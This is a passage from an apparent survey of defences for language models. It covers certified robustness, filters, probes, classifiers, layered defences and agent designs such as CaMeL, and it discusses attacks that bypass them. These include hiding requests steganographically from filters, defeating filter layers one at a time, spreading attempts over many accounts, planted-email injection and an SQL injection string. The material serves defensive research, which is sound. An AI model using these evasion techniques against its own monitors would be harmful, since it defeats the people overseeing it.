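A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that another team checked one certifier with formal verification software and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance. Another common fault is estimating L with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

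### Certificates for prompts

Distance is harder to define for text, so certificates for language models usually count words or tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which protects a filter against an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful prompt.

In the simplest version, the attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them must be the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt, the defence blocks the attack, whatever tokens were added.

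Running the filter on harmful prompts with nothing added is enough to find the certified detection rate. A filter built on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of them, and a small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 in its test. The defence let through 97% of safe prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with the classifier.

The computation required rises steeply if the attacker has more freedom. For a 50-token prompt, checking every possible block of up to 20 added tokens takes about 800 runs of the filter. If the attacker can scatter just six tokens anywhere in the prompt, it takes about 18 million. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, even with the small classifier and short prompts. Each extra version the filter checks also adds another chance of a false alarm.

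Attackers can bypass the certificate's guarantee by adding more tokens than it allows, by starting with a harmful prompt that the filter already misses, or by rewording the request. If someone disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as a chemistry lesson, deleting words usually won't recover the plain request. The scheme suits prompt injection even less, since a planted email may contain nothing that a filter would flag as harmful on its own.

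Other certificates rely on deleting random parts of the prompt many times and taking a majority vote over the results. Suppose the defence keeps 10 of a prompt's 100 tokens at random, and an attacker has replaced three. The chance that all three are deleted is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 73%. The attack can therefore affect at most about 27% of the votes, and cannot overturn a majority of 78%. If the attacker rewrites half the prompt, only 0.06% of the samples avoid the changes, so the guarantee no longer holds.

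*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation and also trains the model to cope with the missing words. On Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based jailbreaks from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is an empirical result for one kind of attack, and stronger attacks on text exist.

Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its original proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change, and derives a new guarantee that allows the attack a small chance of success. But the attacker still controls how fragile the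 attack is, and can use a persuasive sentence, which usually still works after a few character changes that might disable a string of nonsense tokens.

### Why a fast filter cannot catch everything

Certificates establish limits on what attackers can do, but there are also provable limits on defenders. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no sufficiently fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

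The main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, cannot use the model's internals to judge a prompt, and must let harmless prompts through. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick for its maker to produce, but everyone else needs a long, fixed computation to solve it, even with many processors working in parallel.

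The attack in the proof works as follows:

1. A language model writes by making random choices among likely words. If someone replaces the random numbers with bits of their own, it still writes ordinary text, and anyone with the same model can work backwards from the text to the bits.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that it looks like random bits. They add a time-lock puzzle whose solution is the key.
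3. They use these bits to write an innocent-looking prompt, such as a question about gardening.
4. The large model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle.

A fast filter that could tell such prompts from real gardening questions would detect the hidden contents without solving the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption.

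The puzzle in the proof is to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n each time, where n is the product of two secret primes. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the repeated squaring. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, and get the answer from 2⁴ = 16. If the primes are very large, nobody else can find them, and t can be set so that the repeated squaring takes more time than the filter has but not more than the model has.

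Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key and alone holds the matching private key, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, provided it cannot break the encryption. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It applies only if harm is hard to recognise in the answer itself, as it might be in a complicated business plan with a concealed purpose, because a filter can block answers that are easily recognised as harmful.

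The result does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, a filter that reads the model's internal activity, or training the model itself to refuse. Ball and colleagues doubt the value of an equally powerful filter, because its owner would have to make sure it is safe too, and could then use it in place of the original model. Their objection seems hasty, because a filter only has to judge prompts, which is a narrower job than answering them and may be easier to test.

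The theorem also shows only that such models exist. The model in the proof is built to look for hidden messages, while an ordinary chatbot would answer the gardening question. The result applies most directly to a model that its owner cannot trust, perhaps because someone has planted a backdoor in it. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it does not show that existing chatbots have this weakness. A simpler version of the problem is more likely in practice, since a small filter may miss a coded or indirect request that a large model can follow.

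### Proofs and real attackers

A certificate is most useful when something outside the defender's control limits the attacker to the certified set. The attacks that companies worry about most are rarely limited in this way. A planted email has no original version to measure a radius from, and a pirate who films a television screen changes nearly every pixel by more than any current certificate allows. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and warn that users may expect too much of a "guaranteed" defence.

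Even so, a stronger attack cannot lower a correctly computed certified accuracy, a guarantee that the twelve defences tested by Nasr and colleagues lacked. To get around a sound certificate, an attacker has to leave the certified set, and the defender knows that set's boundary in advance.

The impossibility theorem has less to do with today's failures. The attacks that got past the filters in that study needed no cryptography, and better filters could stop some of them. According to the theorem, however, no amount of such improvement can make a fast, separate filter safe for every model.

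Both kinds of proof are about which inputs reach a model or change its answer. A proof about which actions are available to an agent can avoid that question. If an assistant has no means of sending mail outside the company, an email cannot make it do so, even by persuading it to try.

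## Filters, monitors and defences that respond during an attack

Preventing an email assistant from sending mail outside the company removes one kind of harm, but a chatbot can do damage just by correctly answering a question, such as how to make a nerve agent. AI companies therefore use smaller programs to check for dangerous requests to their strongest models and dangerous answers from them. However, Ball and colleagues proved that a fast filter cannot be perfect for every model, and Nasr and colleagues got past all four injection detectors they tried. The companies' own filters are narrower, mostly recognising requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and hundreds of people have spent thousands of hours attacking them.

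### From prompt to refusal

Before a message reaches a guarded model, an input classifier, usually a smaller language model, scores how likely the message is to be harmful. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the user gets a refusal and the guarded model never answers.

If the message passes, the main model starts to process it and produces activations for every token. A probe is a tiny classifier that reads those activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the probe's work at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many.

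An output classifier then reads the reply as the model writes it. Chat services show replies a few words at a time and cannot take back what the user has already read, so this classifier has to judge unfinished text. It learns in training to predict, from each partial reply, whether the complete one will be harmful. When the score crosses the threshold, the service stops the reply, and even a small delay in stopping matters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that they at first thought someone had beaten their whole system, but then found that a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

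### The price of false alarms

Almost all the traffic through a filter is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate means refusing many harmless requests. Suppose a chat service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly refuses 0.38% of harmless requests will stop 950 attacks and refuse about 380,000 harmless requests, or 400 for every attack stopped. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05%, it will refuse about 50,000, or 53 for every attack stopped. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop only 40 more attacks a day, so a company will hesitate to do it if it also means tens of thousands of extra refusals.

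Google DeepMind quantified this trade-off when it built filters for requests to its Gemini models that might help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of its errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate question about computer security. The chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of legitimate security questions. An average false-alarm rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

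### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed tests of such a system. The company starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the resulting text and a pool of harmless conversations. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

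The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and people who cannot check the answers themselves need reliable help with most of them. In Anthropic's test, the most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If each step of a ten-step process had that chance, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration. It assumes the steps are independent, but an attacker who finds a wording that works at one step will probably reuse it at the next.

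In that test, 183 active participants tried to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports. None had answers to all ten questions, even when an answer counted if it gave only half the detail that an unguarded model would. In many of the best reports, participants exploited the scoring more than the filters. They reworded questions until they seemed innocent, or asked for very long answers that scored points by covering everything.

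The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. A later version, built from a smaller model, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. It let through fewer than 5% of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 86% for Claude without classifiers. But the 4,700 hours of human attacks were all against the prototype, so they are weak evidence about the later version, which is much more permissive.

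Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page accompanying the paper, describes a week-long public test in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

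### Reading both halves of a conversation

The 2025 system checked requests with one classifier and replies with another, so neither classifier had access to both. In later tests, Anthropic found jailbreaks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request.

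They also found that jailbreaks of this type make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such jailbreaks. Someone who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive bad advice, though the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can look for ones that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of it. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe checked every exchange and passed the most suspicious 5.5% to the classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

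The table compares four systems that people attacked for rewards. A "serious hole" is an attack that got the system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the usual detail.

| System | Cost, relative to the old pair | Serious holes found | Attack attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
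| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Assuming the old pair added about 24% to the cost of running Claude, as in 2025, the newest system adds less than 1%. That saving is large and well supported, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of holes are small. If the first and last systems in the table were equally easy to break, the last one would still have so few holes by chance about one time in seven.

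Participants in the reward programme spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one in the third system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in a reward programme is therefore poor evidence that a system can withstand the strongest attackers.

### Probes for Gemini

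A probe that works on short messages can fail on long ones. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. If 50 tokens asking for help with a cyberattack sit among a million tokens of ordinary code, and the probe averages its score over all of them, the request gets about 1/20,000 of the weight in that average. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

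The researchers had the probe average over windows of ten tokens and keep the highest result, so that the surrounding text could not dilute a short dangerous passage. This avoided training the probe on long prompts, which was 22 times as expensive. The new probe missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, which contain many windows that could each trigger a false alarm.

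Overall, the probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash for the 8% of cases in which the probe's output was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

Both filters did much worse when another model rewrote each attack as part of a natural-sounding story. The probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 21%. The prompts were a fixed set, rewritten without feedback from the filters, so an attacker who kept revising them using such feedback would presumably do better. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

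### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On questions about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

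A fortyfold increase is real progress, but it comes from only two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields, and seven hours is only one working day for one person. The increase doesn't extend to everything a model should refuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says a jailbreak takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says that some providers' latest models take about half an hour to break, while others' take about five hours.

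More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack in a public attack contest. Their scores on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort companies put into their defences, which fits the history of Anthropic's classifiers.

### When layers multiply

If one filter misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, the two together might be expected to miss 1%. This is correct only if they fail independently. In general, the share of attacks that gets past both filters A and B is

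P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

Suppose filters A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks. If the same disguises get past both filters, B may miss 70 of the 100 attacks that A misses. Adding B then reduces the miss rate only from 10% to 7%.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested three simple layers of defence on two small open models. A self-reminder repeats the model's safety rules after the user's message. Spotlighting, which also appeared in the email contest, marks the message as data. An output check has the model reread its reply without the rest of the conversation and withhold it if it looks harmful.

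With no defence, a fixed set of prompts succeeded against the model Qwen2.5-7B 34.0% of the time. The self-reminder reduced this to 23.3% and spotlighting to 20.3%. If each had blocked the same proportion of attacks in combination as it did alone, the rate would have fallen to about 14%, but it fell only to 18.3%. Both defences rely on the model obeying an extra instruction, so a message that gets it to ignore one may well get it to ignore the other. The output check doesn't rely on this, and adding it brought the rate down to 9.7%.

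Bayoumi and colleagues also point out that 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting under an adaptive attack got past the self-reminder too. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the self-reminder failed on 60% of all requests. If the two defences failed independently, about 60% of the requests that got past spotlighting would still have got past the self-reminder.

For the adaptive attack, a second small language model had up to ten attempts at each request and could read the replies.

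| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| All three layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The three layers together were the strongest defence on both models, but on Llama their lead over the self-reminder alone could be due to chance. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests worded to look dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Only 20 of the 113 wrongful refusals came from the output check, so a version with a lighter input layer might do better.

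An earlier design applied its defences only to requests that a classifier marked as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's newest system has a similar weak point, because no other classifier checks the exchanges the probe lets through. The probe therefore has to catch nearly every attack, however good the classifier behind it is.

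Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared their scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. However, the exchanges were a fixed collection, and an attacker who knew about the probe and the classifier could look for prompts that fool both.

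Layers can also interfere with one another. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of 13 defences against prompt injection in agents, notes that a layer that changes the text or the available tools can affect the layers that follow. The study treats each order of the same defences as a separate case.

Layers that fail independently may still not help much against an attacker who can defeat them one at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline from an input filter, a model and an output filter. They let the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate. The best existing attack they tried never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous questions. An attack that found a way past each layer in turn and then combined them succeeded 71% of the time, but it required knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. A version developed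 entirely on a different pipeline succeeded against this one 33% of the time.

An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt can work on one layer at a time and needs far fewer tries, as with the planted email that had to pass three stages. A service can make this harder by sending the same refusal whichever layer acted. Timing may still partly reveal the layer, since a reply that stops halfway has evidently passed the input filter.

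### Defences that change during an attack

If a filter stays the same, an attacker can adapt to it and try again as many times as they like. A company that runs its own service can also watch for attacks and respond while they are under way.

One defence is to detect related queries. An attacker who sees only an image classifier's answers usually has to submit many slightly different versions of a picture. The defender can store a fingerprint of each picture and reject any that is too similar to an earlier one. This worked very well against the attacks of the time. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) then broke several such defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their method uses its first queries to find out how similar two pictures can be before the defence rejects one, and then keeps later queries far enough apart. It raised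 attack success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

*Adversarial Markov Games*, another study from that year, by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, trained attacks and defences against each other. It found that a hardened model also needed defences that controlled how the system responded. Adaptive attacks could get round these defences, so the defences had to adapt too, much as spammers and spam filters adapted to each other in 2004. Related queries are harder to spot with chatbots than with image classifiers, because two jailbreaks can express the same idea in different words.

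A defender can also limit what the attacker learns from each attempt. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on 100 requests with Qwen's replies hidden, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. Against all three layers it still succeeded on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 for the fixed prompts. But in the contests run by Jain and colleagues, attackers who could see nothing of their earlier rounds never won. The difference may be that Bayoumi's attacker could still see its own failed prompts and try something else. Hiding the replies seems to help little if the attacker can still see its earlier prompts.

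Questions about weapons are a partial exception, because an attacker without expertise may not know whether an answer is any good. Anthropic notes that participants in its public test got immediate feedback from an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

Patching is probably the most useful response. *Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), tested how much a defender can learn from a single example of each kind of jailbreak. A language model writes many variations on the example, and the defender trains an input classifier on them. The best classifier cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks more than 240-fold, and of less similar ones more than 15-fold. But these attacks did not adapt to the defence, and KataGo's developer found that a patch for one ring attack did not stop others.

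A company can only patch a jailbreak it knows about. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays people who report universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems. Some reports come through government action instead. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restriction at the end of the month, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Nobody can restrict access to an open model in this way, because its developer no longer controls the copies.

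Companies can also suspend users who keep setting off the filters, but false alarms limit how strict they can be. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages at random. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would set it off about 3.65 times a year. A rule that suspends anyone with three alarms in a year would catch about 70% of such users. If the rule required three alarms on the same day, it would catch only about 6 in 100,000 of them a year. In practice, though, false alarms are not random, and a chemistry teacher's may all come on the day they prepare a lesson.

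A patient attacker can also stay within the second rule. Someone who needs 500 flagged attempts and makes two a day per account will take 250 days with one account, but five days with 50. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open accounts and whether the company can tell that the same person controls them.

### When a higher price is enough

Suppose a jailbreak costs C to find, is worth v to the attacker for each day it works, and lasts T days before the company patches it. It is worth finding when

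v × T > C.

If an attack costs $14,000 and earns $1,000 a day, the attacker breaks even after two weeks, and a patch within one week makes the attack a loss. Better filters raise the cost of an attack, and faster patches leave less time to recover it, so using both makes attacks less profitable. This reasoning applies to attackers who want to make money, such as someone who sells access to a jailbroken model. It applies much less to someone planning a mass killing, because one evening of good answers may be all they need, and a patch the next morning would come too late.

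The effort an attack takes also depends on which other techniques the attacker could use. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these, and 500 that experts had helped to choose, on four leading models. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

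| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, with experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, leaving out any method that revises a prompt based on the model's response. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound only on the cost of this kind of search, and an adaptive attacker might find a jailbreak for less. The low prices are more informative, because if a static attack costs $58, an attacker who can adapt has no reason to pay more.

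If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that security across the industry therefore depends heavily on the least secure models available. An attacker who can get the same help from Grok only has to get past Grok's defences, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their filters. Their spending still matters if their models can help with something that the less secure models cannot.

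Even then, the advantage is temporary. AISI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, and anyone can cheaply remove an open model's refusals. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability is coming but attackers cannot easily use it. A filter that holds for six months is useful if, in that time, hospitals and power companies repair the software that the next open model could help someone attack.

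## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

While filters and patches aim to stop an attack from reaching or deceiving a model, other defences restrict what the model can do once deceived. They assume that some attacks will succeed, which is realistic for agents. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, an adaptive attacker hijacked coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, and argue that protection must come from outside the model.

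### Why prompt injection persists

Prompt injection persists because instructions and documents reach a language model as one sequence of tokens. Any markers around the documents are just more tokens in that sequence.

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer with the command `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'` and pastes whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every customer.

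Parameterised queries, rather than better detection of malicious input, solved this problem, which is known as SQL injection. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the name, so it treats `x' OR 'a'='a` as a customer's name and finds no match.

This works because SQL's grammar determines which characters are commands and which are values. English grammar doesn't make that distinction, so only context shows whether "Send the report to Ana" is an order, a quotation or a record of what a meeting decided. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor further training reliably made models separate instructions from data.

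Even a perfect separation would not be enough, because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines prompt injection by authority instead of wording. Text is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In one example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over damaged goods and take the refund from the platform's order record, which gives $899.99. The buyer's evidence states that policy adds $175 for repairs. This statement contains no instruction, but it is still an attack because buyers have no authority over refunds.

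### Three old rules and one task

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send the report to the address in my meeting notes." Three rules from 1970s computer security apply to this task.

The rule of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that needs only to read two files and send one email should therefore be unable to delete files or make payments. A planted instruction to do either will then fail, however persuasive it is.

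Complete mediation means checking every action, every time. A reference monitor does the checking, and James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set three requirements for one: every access must go through it, it must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough to verify. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *Composable Trust for Language Models* that a list of rules in a model's prompt meets none of these requirements. For instance, later text can override the rules, or the model may not take them into account.

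Kenneth Biba's rules of 1977 protect integrity by giving every program and every piece of data a level of trust. In one version, a program that reads less trusted data falls to the level of that data:

new level = min(old level, level of the data).

A program may not change anything above its own level. Suppose the user's request has level 3, the notes have level 2 because colleagues can edit them, and sending mail requires level 3. Once the assistant has read the notes, it falls to level 2 and can no longer send mail. This is safe but not very useful, since most tasks involve reading something before acting on it.

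Newer systems avoid the problem by giving levels to individual values. In Shkolnikov's design, a value made from several sources takes the lowest of their levels, and an action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it reach a set level. Because the number of levels is finite, Shkolnikov could go through the combinations to prove that untrusted text cannot choose the operation or authorise an action. The proof assumes that the surrounding software gave each input the right level.

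### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, splits the work between two language models and tracks where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its parts in *CaMeLoT*, a paper that extends it. For the request about the meeting notes, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no documents. It writes a short program:

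```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Which address should get the report?", notes)
report  = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined reader, a second language model without tools. The reader returns an address, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planner.
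4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so its label says so.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the labels on the recipient and the report and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the last ten emails as well. The planner never sees this line, so the program has no step that forwards emails. The reader sees it and may be fooled, but at worst it returns the wrong address.

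An attacker may want only to change the address. Suppose they replace the one in the notes with their own. The plan is correct and the reader copies the address faithfully, so only the policy can stop the attack. The table compares three possible policies.

| Policy for sending | True address in the notes | Attacker's address in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| The user must have typed the recipient's address | Blocked | Blocked |
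| The notes count as a trusted source | Sent | Sent to the attacker |
| The recipient must already have access to the report | Sent if they have access | Blocked, unless the attacker has access |

The first two policies treat the true and false addresses alike, because both come from the same source. The third protects a confidential report, but it blocks the honest task if the report is meant for a new client. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. Here, the agent might take the name from the notes and the address from the company directory.

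CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express rules about order. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Their extension translates the planner's program into a diagram of every path it might take, then checks the paths against such rules before the program runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the path and tries again. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, the extension caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows what the extension adds but doesn't measure how often real plans break such rules.

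### How many tasks CaMeL completes

CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office, in the first version of its paper. In a revised version it completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the 77% was measured with OpenAI's o3 model. A better planner probably explains much of the rise, because a weak one often writes programs that don't do what the user wanted.

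Later tests found much larger losses. They include those in *AutoDojo*, by Ma and colleagues, and *APEX* (2026), which presents a rival defence. The results below are for tasks without an attack, except possibly the o3 figures, which Narisetty and colleagues say were measured under attack.

| Test | Model | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised CaMeL paper | o3 | 84% | 77% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | | 51% |
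| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% |
| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% | 39% |
| *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average of five models | 95% | 13% |

The two results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are closer than they look because Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's 40 workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files. CaMeL did best on these tasks in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, and without them their result falls from 51% to 37%.

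But the choice of tasks can't explain the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the *APEX* test, CaMeL completed 74 of 97 tasks. Even if these included all 40 workspace tasks, it completed at least 34 of the other 57, whereas Ma and colleagues recorded 22. The difference may come from how each team set CaMeL up. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format, and some tools don't come with one.

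The 13% is from a different set of tasks, in which important values such as refund amounts come from outside documents. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their own policies for CaMeL, so the result partly reflects those policies.

Better planners will recover only some of the lost tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL, it failed to complete 48 tasks. In 22 of them, the plan did not achieve what the user asked. A policy blocked most of the other 26, and a better planner could complete those only if it found another way to do them within the policy.

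### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, also from 2025, labels data for integrity and confidentiality, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before an important action. Progent, from the same year, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. The comparison below draws on Narisetty and colleagues.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Integrity and confidentiality labels | Tool name and arguments |
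| Knows where a value came from | Yes | Yes | No |
| Works with an existing agent | No, developers must rewrite the agent | No, developers must adopt its planner | Yes, it can sit between the agent and its tools |
| Reported cost or result | About 2.8 times as many tokens | No headline figure | Attack success on AgentDojo down from 39.9% to 1.0% |

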